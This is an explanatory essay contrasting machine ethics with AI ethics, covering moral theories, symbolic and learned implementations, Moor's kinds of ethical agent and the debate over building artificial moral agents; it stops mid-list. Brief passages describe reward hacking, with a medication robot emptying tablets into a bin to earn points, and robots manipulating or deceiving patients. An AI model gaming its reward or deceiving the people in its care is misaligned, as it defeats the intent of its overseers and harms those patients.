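# How machine ethics differs from AI ethics, and why most machine-ethics approaches are formal and logic-based

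## The moral theories and kinds of AI the subject draws on

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can represent and apply moral considerations in their own decisions. AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people build, use and govern AI, and many authors count machine ethics as part of it. Both fields draw on moral philosophy, and machine ethics also draws on methods from computer science.

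A robot in an assisted-living home brings a mentally competent adult his medication, and he refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind him later, or notify a nurse. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe programming Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, for a very similar case. Nao brings a patient medication, issues reminders and e-mails an overseer when necessary. The overseer, typically a physician, first enters the time the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the dose could do, and how long it would take for that good to be lost. These entries already reflect a view of what matters morally in the case, and people with other moral theories would want different ones.

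### Four ways to judge the refusal

Philosophers commonly divide theories of ethics into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) starts its classification of ethical machines from the same three. Particularism is instead a position on whether morality consists of principles at all.

Consequentialists judge a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they first specify which states of affairs are good in themselves, then count as right whatever choice produces the most of that good. Utilitarians, the most familiar consequentialists, identify the good with pleasure, happiness or some other form of welfare. To decide about the tablet, they need to know how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how much another reminder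 would annoy the resident, and who else the decision affects.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, turned this arithmetic into a program called JEREMY. For each action and each person affected, the user picks a level of pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose that accepting the refusal is somewhat likely to leave the resident very unwell, which gives −2 × 0.5 = −1.0. Reminding him again will very likely irritate him a little before he takes the tablet, which gives −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Notifying the nurse irritates him just as much and is somewhat likely to inconvenience her, which gives −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. The program therefore recommends a reminder. If the likelihood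 of serious illness falls to 0.2, accepting the refusal scores −0.4 and the program recommends that instead.

A fourth option is to crush the tablet into his porridge without telling him. He feels no irritation and does not fall ill, so this option scores about zero, which beats the other three. Critics of consequentialism object that it permits too much because of results like this. Their standard example is a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. A consequentialist can reply by counting respected refusals among the goods to maximise, but the theory would still permit hiding the tablet if deceiving one resident kept the staff from deceiving two. A practical difficulty, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?*, is that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so the full calculation may be beyond any computer.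 JEREMY avoids this problem only because its user supplies the estimates.

Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, and in the most familiar versions of deontology some choices are wrong however good their effects. Each agent must obey the norm, even when breaking it once would prevent two breaches by others. Deontologists also recognise permissions, so an act can be acceptable even if an alternative would do more good. They would therefore rule out the porridge, but may permit accepting the refusal even if the resident ends up worse off.

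A deontologist mostly needs to know what kind of act is involved and what standing the patient's refusal has. Anderson and colleagues take three tests of a fully autonomous decision from biomedical ethics. The patient must understand his situation and the likely results of going without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears. In one of their cases, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. His decision passes the tests, so the health worker should accept it. Nao's overseer enters nothing about these tests because the Andersons assumed a competent patient. Some deontologists would also ask whether the agent intends the harm, and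 others whether it causes the harm or merely fails to prevent it.

A virtue ethicist begins with character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply settled disposition to notice, value, feel and choose in certain ways. Exercising a virtue well takes practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter most. People acquire this wisdom largely through experience. A kind and sensible carer might notice that the resident refused just as his daughter walked in, guess that he was embarrassed, and come back in half an hour. She bases much of her judgment on his tone of voice and what she knows of him.

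In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a joint paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) set aside character-based ethics as less useful for machines because it does not specifically address individual actions. That seems too hasty, since virtue ethicists have answered the same complaint by pointing to rules such as "do what is honest" and to the many vice words that tell people what to avoid. "Do not be inconsiderate" does give guidance on whether a machine should issue a fifth reminder, but it does not help an engineer write a program that can detect when a reminder would be inconsiderate.

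Particularists deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles. Their most prominent argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose funniness can be a reason to make it at a party. At a funeral, its funniness might be a reason to keep quiet. The same can be true of refusals. The resident's refusal usually counts in favour of leaving him alone, but if he refused because he mistook the robot for a burglar, it counts in favour of fetching the nurse. A defender of principles can answer that the principle was always about informed refusals, and the particularist will then look for a counterexample to the revised principle. Holism alone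 does not settle the matter, because some considerations might still count the same way in every case. If particularists are right, no designer can draw up in advance a complete list of what the robot should look for.

### Ross's prima facie duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) held a view between those of the particularists and those who want exceptionless principles. He thought there were several basic duties, none of them absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good (beneficence), and not to harm others (non-maleficence). Anderson and colleagues use a list of seven that adds justice and self-improvement.

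Ross called these prima facie duties. Each one gives a reason for or against an act, and a weightier reason can override it. He regretted the Latin phrase because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. An overridden duty is still real. Even if the robot is right to call the nurse against the resident's wishes, his wishes count against the call. Ross held that avoiding harm generally matters more than doing good, so only a substantial benefit can justify injuring someone. But he offered no formula for weighing duties, and did not think that one could deduce what to do in a given case from the list of duties.

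For a programmer this is a serious gap. Anderson and colleagues complain that a person left to weigh the duties by intuition can rationalise almost anything. In their medical work they use non-maleficence, beneficence and a further duty of respect for autonomy, and score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from +2 to −2. In the case of the religious patient, trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on these duties, in order, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Adding the scores gives 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, but they think accepting is correct. A program therefore needs some other rule for combining the duties, and a source for that rule.

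People who live and work with such cases also seem to rank their values differently depending on the stakes. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all stakeholder groups agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care when he declines a therapy session the robot has reminded him about. But one response put safety first when the worry was that staff would be unable to find a resident afterwards. This roughly fits Ross's theory. Allen and colleagues compare absolute duties to what engineers call hard constraints, which a program may never violate, and prima facie duties to soft constraints, which it may stretch to pursue other goals.

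### Symbolic AI and learned AI

To implement a moral theory on a computer, someone must choose a technique. The main choice is between symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them, and learned AI, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to fit data or increase its reward.

Symbolic AI needs three ideas from logic. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the resident has refused the tablet". A rule says that if certain propositions hold, then another does. An inference is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while everything it starts from is true. Here is a small symbolic program for the tablet:

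- Fact: the resident has refused the tablet.
- Fact: missing the tablet will cause severe harm.
- Fact: the resident does not understand what the tablet is for.
- Rule: if a resident refuses a medicine, and missing it will cause severe harm, and he does not understand what it is for, then the robot should notify the nurse.

These four lines validly imply that the robot should notify the nurse, but validity doesn't guarantee that the lines are true. If the microphone picked up "in a minute" and the software recorded a refusal, the inference is still valid and the nurse makes a wasted trip. Charisi and colleagues identify translating the situation into logic as a weak point of the approach, since continuous sensor readings have to be turned into true-or-false propositions and a phrase like "severe harm" has to be given one clear interpretation. They see symbolic methods as best suited to limited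 settings where designers can predict the situations, so that people can settle the ethical theory and check the system against it before anyone uses it. A rehabilitation ward is one such setting. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an assistive robot that supports patients' exercise and diet there under nine explicit rules, each with a label such as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

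With learned AI, nobody writes the rule about the nurse. Suppose the home has kept records of four earlier refusals, each rated from 0 to 2 for the harm at stake and for the resident's understanding.

| Harm if missed | Resident's understanding | What the nurse did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Accepted the refusal |
| 0 | 0 | Accepted the refusal |
| 1 | 0 | Reminded again |
| 2 | 1 | Reminded again |

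The program computes a score, harm − *w* × understanding, and reminds the resident whenever the score is above zero. It begins with *w* = 0, which gives the first record a score of 2, so the program would wrongly remind a man whose refusal the nurse accepted. Training raises *w* in steps of 0.5 until the program matches the nurse's decision in every record, at *w* = 1. The program now leaves well-informed residents alone, although no line in it mentions informed refusal. It would have learned the nurse's bad habits just as easily. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn in a broadly similar way but have vastly more adjustable numbers, and a person can no longer tell what each one does.

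The program can learn from rewards instead of records. A designer might give it a point each time the resident swallows a tablet and let it try different responses. It would probably end up pestering him unless the designer also deducted points for that.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) introduced the division that most of the field still uses, between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Tolmeijer and colleagues credit them with the first high-level classification of its kind. In a top-down approach, the designer starts from stated principles, perhaps a whole ethical theory, and builds a decision procedure around them, as in JEREMY. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or experience, as with the nurse's records. A hybrid approach combines the two. For example, the designer could start with Ross's duties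 and use past cases to decide how to weigh them against one another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives an existing system for each. Marcello Guarini's neural network (2006) learned from moral dilemmas with known answers, though Guarini conceded that learning from cases was not enough on its own. MoralDM, a top-down program by Dehghani and colleagues (2011), uses utilitarian reasoning unless a "sacred value" is at stake, when it switches to deontology. LIDA, a hybrid associated with Wallach and Allen, models a large part of human cognition. The encyclopedia's objection is that a model of how people make moral decisions doesn't establish how they ought to make them. The same objection applies to the nurse's records, which show what she did but not whether she was right.

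Charisi and colleagues find that top-down approaches go naturally with symbolic techniques and bottom-up approaches with learned ones, but the Andersons' program is an exception. It learns from cases that ethicists have already judged, so it is bottom-up, but the rules it learns are logical ones that a person can read. Because the two distinctions are separate, "hybrid" can refer to a mix of either kind. Wallach and Allen use it for a machine that begins with rules or values and then modifies them. Charisi and colleagues also use it for any system that combines symbolic techniques with learned ones.

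## What machine ethics studies and what AI ethics studies

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. The field took shape in 2005, at a symposium of AAAI, an American association of AI researchers. AAAI lists the chairs as Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, who also built JEREMY. The organisers said machine ethics concerned how machines behave towards their users and towards other machines. They distinguished it from computer ethics, which usually dealt with hacking, software ownership and privacy, and in which only people did moral reasoning. In AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021), a participant at a later meeting traces much of the field's work to the discussions at the 2005 symposium.

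In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use machines. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, while a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, moves around the room by itself. As long as a machine is only a tool, people are responsible for using it properly, and the ethics of its use is a branch of applied ethics. Once people want a machine to work unsupervised, they have to give it moral principles or a procedure for finding them, because having to supervise it constantly would remove the benefit of having it.

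This contrast leaves out much of AI ethics, which also covers the people who design, sell and regulate AI, and effects on society that no single user causes. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a wider division between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects. Topics in the first part include privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and employment, while those in the second include machine ethics and artificial moral agency.

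One product can raise problems of both kinds. The Andersons describe a demonstration video in which a simple reminder robot asks the woman in its care to show it her empty pillbox, then lectures her on the importance of her medication. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing suggests that she knows. Later, when she has guests, she tells the robot to go away. It replies "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off. The relative's watching is a problem for AI ethics, however well the robot behaves. The lecture is a problem for machine ethics, because a robot with a better decision procedure would have treated a competent adult with more respect. The remark about love is a problem for both, because someone at the company chose to let the robot hint at affection it cannot give, and a robot that could check its own remarks for deception would not have made this one.

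| | Machine ethics | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | How should the machine decide? | How should people build, use and govern AI? |
| Whose conduct is at issue | The machine's | That of developers, users, companies and governments |
| Typical product | A decision procedure | A guideline, an audit or a law |
| Method | Moral theory combined with programming, proofs and simulations | Moral and political argument, social research, legal analysis |
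| Test of success | The machine chooses acceptably and can give acceptable reasons | People and institutions behave better |

Susan Leigh Anderson argues that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour, in language they understand, by a principle they find intuitively acceptable. Testing this requires cases on which people agree, and a program that gives the wrong answer in one of them has failed. Where the right behaviour is controversial, Anderson advises against letting machines act on their own. AI ethicists have more trouble telling whether they have succeeded, because a company can ignore a guideline for years without anyone finding fault with the guideline. Their guidelines have largely converged on the same principles, but critics doubt that the guidelines have much effect on how companies develop AI, and some suspect "ethics washing".

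### One app and three requests

A "nudification" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. AI ethicists and lawmakers ask whether anyone may offer one. The people in the photographs have usually not agreed, the pictures can humiliate them or help someone blackmail them, and the app has few uses that would make up for these harms. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that a ban on these apps under the EU's AI Act had begun to apply. The question here is about the supplier's conduct. Lawmakers can reasonably ban a product because most of its uses are wrongful, even if some customers have the consent of the person pictured.

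Machine ethicists start with how an image model should respond to a request. Suppose a model in a general photo editor receives three requests. A man uploads a picture of a colleague and asks to see her without clothes. A nursing lecturer asks for an unclothed figure, of nobody in particular, for a lesson on burns. A painter uploads a photograph, says it shows her, and asks for a nude study. The model should refuse the man and help the lecturer. The painter's request is harder because the model cannot check that she is the woman in the photograph.

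A consequentialist designer would estimate how often such claims are false. Suppose one in ten is false, an honest painter gains 1 unit of good from the study, and a woman whose picture someone else has used suffers 20 units of harm. The expected value of complying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the model should refuse. If only one claim in a hundred is false, the expected value rises to 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, and the model should comply. A deontologist may object to the second result because the woman in that hundredth photograph did not consent, and other people's pleasure in their portraits does not change that. The designer has to choose between these answers or avoid the choice, for example by requiring proof of identity.

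Neither inquiry replaces the other. A company that intends to obey the ban still has to decide how its photo editor will respond to the painter. If someone built an app that judged every request correctly, lawmakers would still have to ask who checks that it does, and what happens when someone copies it and removes the part that judges requests. A developer might also remove the model's ability to produce nudes. The model would then have no moral decision to make, but the lecturer could no longer get her illustration from it.

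### Disputes over the names

Many researchers treat machine ethics as part of AI ethics, as does Müller's arrangement. On this view, a contrast between the two is valid if it means machine ethics versus the rest of AI ethics, as it usually does.

Some philosophers divide the work by discipline instead. They use "artificial morality" for the branch of AI in which researchers try to give systems moral capacities, and "machine ethics" for the branch of ethics that examines the issues this raises. In the narrow sense, machine ethics covers which moral standards a machine should follow, and in the wider sense it also covers whether anyone should build such machines and how they would affect individuals and society. These philosophers would count an argument that no robot should ever decide to kill as machine ethics, whereas the Andersons' distinction would place it in the ethics of people who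 use machines.

Others object that "machine ethics" is too broad and that authors confuse it with robot ethics. They prefer the term "computational ethics" for the work of embedding ethics in AI systems. Many authors make none of these distinctions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention "machine morality" as another name for the field, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik do the same with "artificial morality" in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025).

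The confusion partly reflects who does the work. Moral philosophers want to know what machines ought to do and which machines ought to exist, while computer scientists want to know what kinds of morality they can implement. Joint projects can go wrong when engineers oversimplify a value to fit a formula they can maximise, or when philosophers insist on something like consciousness that nobody knows how to program. Renaming the field will not solve these problems. Two surveys of "machine ethics" may therefore cover rather different literatures, so readers who compare their findings need to check first what each survey included.

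### Machine ethics and AI alignment

Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote their paper because researchers often use "machine ethics" and "AI alignment" interchangeably. On their account, machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques to make AI behave as people intend. They consider alignment the older concern. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose matches theirs. Machine ethicists draw mostly on moral philosophy, whereas alignment researchers, when they need an account of values, tend to use political philosophy or social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

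The two authors also think alignment researchers are gloomy about AI, while machine ethicists are hopeful that it can do good. This contrast is doubtful, because the organisers of the 2005 symposium were partly responding to fear of autonomous machines.

A more useful difference appears if a model gives the man with his colleague's photograph the fake nude he asks for. The model has done what its user intended, but a machine ethicist would say that it behaved badly. Whether an alignment researcher would agree depends on how they define alignment. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe its goal as matching what people intend, but also as matching "(shared) human values", and the model fails by the second definition. The closer alignment researchers come to that definition, the more their problem resembles that of machine ethics.

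This bears on the paper's boldest claim, that alignment's connection with ethics is "rather weak". The claim mainly concerns research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One problem there is reward hacking, where the program finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. A medication robot that earned a point for each empty pillbox might tip the tablets into the bin. Another is goal misgeneralisation, where a program learns a goal that happened to fit its training and then pursues it in situations where it does not fit. The claim is correct to the extent that engineers can study both problems without taking a view on right and wrong, since the same faults could occur in a program that plays video games.

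The claim that alignment has only weak ties to ethics is much less convincing once someone has to choose the values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik themselves cite a survey of alignment by Ji and colleagues that names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and "ethicality", meaning a system's commitment to human norms and values. They also quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sees the task as selecting principles suited to a world where people reasonably disagree about value, without first identifying the true moral theory. One method they take from him is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own wealth, abilities or social position. How to treat people who disagree is itself a contested ethical question. So alignment has weak ties to the moral theories that machine ethicists like to implement, but fairly strong ties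 to ethics in a broader sense that includes political philosophy.

Those ties can be looser in practice than in theory. To train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to compare its answers and turn their choices into rewards. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe this as reaching an "overlapping consensus", another idea from Rawls. That description is generous, because Rawls meant an agreement on principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, and a company can average the ratings of people who have no principle in common. Vishwanath and Slavkovik do see a related problem in that the result depends on whose feedback the developers include, and values change after training. They mention Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgments of American participants, as a project that could be said to belong to both fields.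 Its developers also appealed to Rawls, and Lamberti and colleagues criticised them for leaving out what he meant by justice.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

AI ethics studies the conduct of people who build machines, some of whom are machine ethicists. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents and found all of them inadequate. They define such an agent as a robot that reasons morally without human input at the time, and about more than safety and security. In their reply, *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defended building some of these agents for some purposes.

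One common reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that they will inevitably need it, because they are entering hospitals, homes and armies, where their actions can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in such places but deny that they will therefore need moral reasoning. A therapy dog in a care home could also hurt somebody, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decisions. If the possibility of harm were enough, kettles and alarm clocks would need moral reasoning too. Formosa and Ryan agree about household appliances but think a self-driving car is different, because in an emergency it may have to choose whom to hit, with no time to consult anyone.

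A related argument is that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by limiting where people use them or by making them safer, as with sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. Formosa and Ryan think this works only when safety is enough to determine what a robot should do. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it may do nothing for someone who has fallen in. A triage robot with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. And if safety were all that mattered, the robot in the assisted-living home would make the resident take his tablet even if he refused. They add that a robot needs moral reasoning only when handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. The resident's case often doesn't meet this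 condition, because a nurse is nearby.

Formosa and Ryan's favourite example also supports their case less than it seems to. They imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller number. They call the car a very simple artificial moral agent because its designers have given it an explicit utilitarian principle. But a regulator could put the same rule into a traffic standard, and engineers could then install it much as they install a speed limiter. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could approve of that car while denying that it reasons morally. The disagreement is then about whether a machine that applies a moral rule people chose in advance is doing any moral reasoning of its own, and Formosa and Ryan admit that there are marginal cases. The example of the refused tablet supports their case better, because the right response depends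 on what the particular resident understands and wants, which nobody can determine when the machine is built.

Machine ethicists also point out that complex robots will meet situations their designers did not foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep unpredictable machines where surprises are harmless. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, can make moves its designers never expected without hurting anyone. Robbins later developed this into the idea of "envelopment", which he illustrates with a dishwasher that works inside a box, so it cannot injure anyone. For self-driving cars, the envelope would be a set of roads closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside those roads would still be exposed to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than self-driving cars, and that an animal could still get in. Their objection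 seems right about cars, but it doesn't apply to every machine. A photo editor, for example, can be enveloped fairly easily by making it unable to produce nudes.

Another reason for building moral agents is to stop people from misusing machines, and the photo editor is the example closest to it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that this would restrict people's freedom when it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser lock already makes this mistake, and that a machine able to take her danger into account might not. But the machine would first have to detect the danger, and better moral reasoning would not help it do that, just as it would not help the image model determine whether the painter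 was in the photograph. There is no such doubt in the case of the man and his colleague, so the difficulty of the hard cases is a poor reason for having the model comply in the easy ones.

The argument from public trust is probably the weakest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to say both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that people should trust them. Formosa and Ryan grant that moral reasoning could make a machine less trustworthy. A care robot might, for moral reasons, deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine.

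Some machine ethicists hope for robots that behave better than people, because they would be consistent and never tired or prejudiced. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask by what standard anyone could call such robots better, given how little agreement there is on moral truth, and add that emotions may be necessary for good moral judgment. Formosa and Ryan think it is better to take moral considerations into account before a life-and-death choice, and say this limited point needs no theory of moral truth. A driver about to crash acts on instinct, while a car's computer may have time to take such considerations into account. Whether the computer's choice is better depends on the considerations, since a car that carefully applied a bad principle might do worse than a frightened driver.

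Even a machine that reasoned well could do harm in other ways. People who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously, especially in care work, but think people would still get plenty of practice in their relationships with one another. It may also be unclear whom to blame when a machine does wrong. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of a self-driving car to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for the dog's actions without controlling its every movement, and suggest compulsory insurance to cover the damage. They concede that this may not satisfy people who want a particular person punished.

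If a machine became conscious, owning it might be slavery. Formosa and Ryan mostly set this concern aside because the agents they defend would not be conscious. They add that although enslaving children is wrong, that is no reason to avoid having children. The comparison is strained because companies build robots to work, while most parents have children for other reasons.

*Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from Bonnefon and colleagues that someone could deliberately teach such an agent to behave unethically, and that people who delegate a decision may feel further removed from its victims. It also notes that almost all existing systems give users no influence over the output. This strengthens the old objection that people will never agree on which ethics to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree about a good deal and make moral decisions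 despite their disagreements. But a person makes bad decisions one case at a time, while a manufacturer could build the same disputed judgment into every home robot it sells.

Reiter and colleagues compared ten papers from 2017 to 2024. One, by Formosa and Ryan, advocated developing artificial moral agents. Two opposed it, including one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and seven were neutral. These counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field because a single reviewer found the papers, partly by following citations.

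In practice the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Formosa and Ryan want caution with children and elderly people, and would consider a ban on robots designed to kill. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", but would let academic research continue. That research could still serve another of the reasons on their list, the hope that trying to program ethics will help people understand it. The moratorium would also have a loophole, because a manufacturer could keep selling the car that counts pedestrians as long as it advertised the car as safe rather than ethical.

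## Which machines count as ethical reasoners

Whether the car that counts pedestrians is ethical or merely safe depends on what a machine must do to reason about ethics. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave an often-cited answer in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent. He explained them again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

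### Moor's four kinds of agent

Ethical-impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of Moor's examples is the robot camel jockey. Camel owners in the Gulf states used to put children on their racing camels, because camels run faster with a light rider. The University of Oxford (2017) discussed the case as a question of AI ethics, since the children worked in slavery or something close to it and commentators praised the robots for freeing them. The robot holds no information about children and would ride the same way if it had replaced a well-paid adult.

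Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks the customer's balance and often limits daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the autopilot as another example. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. Machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus sets up a computer to send spam.

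Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Moor thinks these laws are inadequate because a household robot might conclude that it must leave home and prevent harm all over the world. The robots still qualify because they reason from principles, which means an explicit ethical agent can have bad ethics.

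Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things. Normal adults are the standard example.

| Kind of agent | Example | A question for AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact | Robot camel jockey | What do the owners owe the boys whom the robots replaced? |
| Implicit | Cash machine | Who bears the loss when it pays out too little? |
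| Explicit | Asimov's robots | Who may choose the laws? |
| Full | Adult human, and perhaps a future machine | Would it be wrong to own one? |

AI ethics can concern all four kinds. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* likewise concludes from Moor's work that moral assessment begins wherever a technology could do harm or good. Machine ethicists mostly aim at the third kind, explicit agents, as Moor advised. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* he wrote that full agents are too ambitious for now, and that anyone who aims only at implicit agents is "content with too little". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who would rather make machines safe than have them reason about morality, are in effect asking engineers to stop at implicit agents.

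### Agency without a mind

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer is at the bottom of both. In Yale Scientific's example, a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace, but it cannot detect what would make the temperature matter morally, such as a frail person living in the house. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethics may have the reverse.

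In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Wallach described most existing systems as having "operational morality", meaning that their designers more or less know which situations will arise and program the responses in advance. Functional morality begins when designers can no longer do this, so the machine itself has to assess whether its actions could cause harm or breach its duties. Wallach and Allen set out this standard in *Moral Machines*, and the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews approves of it because it does not rule out artificial moral agents from the start.

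Vishwanath and Slavkovik think self-driving cars already have functional morality, because their vision systems can assess dangers to some extent while the car calculates a route. This is a very low standard. A car could meet it by steering around a child exactly as it steers around a bollard, without detecting anything that makes the child matter more.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines moral agency without reference to mental states. It describes a system at a chosen "level of abstraction", a fixed set of features that an observer records. At that level, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. The paper then defines morality as a threshold on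 the recorded features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a medication robot is an agent if it answers residents, starts its round by its own clock, and changes its timing as it learns when they like to take their tablets. If the threshold is three reminders for each refusal, the robot is good as long as it never exceeds three, and evil if it does so even once. A robot with a broken loudspeaker would also be good, because it couldn't give any reminders. The criteria therefore explain how a machine can do good or evil, but a machine can meet them without reasoning about either.

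*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, uses their levels of abstraction to reach a narrower conclusion. A user may see a robot that seems to decide for itself, while its designer sees a table that fixes how it behaves. The reply concludes that if the robot cannot modify the table, it is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma sets much stricter conditions in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, which links moral agency to accountability. A moral agent must choose its acts freely. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next. A moral agent must also know right from wrong, which involves understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make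 a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that all of this presupposes consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

Defenders of artificial moral agents often answer objections by pointing to chess programs. Wallach (2010) notes that these programs can win tournaments although they never get the credit, and Moor notes that they play well without being conscious. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess determine who wins regardless of what made the moves, whereas people often judge an act partly by the reason for it.

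Himma's argument is strongest on whether anyone could properly blame a robot. It is less relevant to whether the robot worked out what to do from a moral premise. A programmer can also test some of Himma's conditions, such as whether the robot applies a rule correctly in clear cases, without settling whether it is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe think the debate focuses too much on the opposition between these two conceptions of moral agency. They would instead ask how far people should include such machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants.

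### Evidence of ethical reasoning

Tolmeijer and colleagues call a machine explicit if people can find normative premises, meaning statements about what is right or required, directly in its program or reasoning. Moor is less strict and requires only that a machine act as if it had general principles. He thinks the best evidence of this is the quality of the justifications it gives.

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object to both kinds of evidence. Many machines are too complex for anyone to inspect their reasoning. Justifications are unreliable because different moral theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, so a machine could produce good reasons that had nothing to do with its behaviour. They propose a test based on predicting the machine's behaviour. A machine is an explicit ethical agent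 in a given choice if the best theory for predicting its behaviour classifies some options as ethical, and nobody can guarantee that it will take one of them.

They also state the distinction formally. Let *A* be the set of options, *G*β the options people's ethical expectations permit, *G*α the options the machine treats as permitted, and *C* the options that would show a defect in the machine.

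- An implicit agent permits only options in *G*β, and those it permits are all ethically equivalent. Everything outside *G*α is in *C*.
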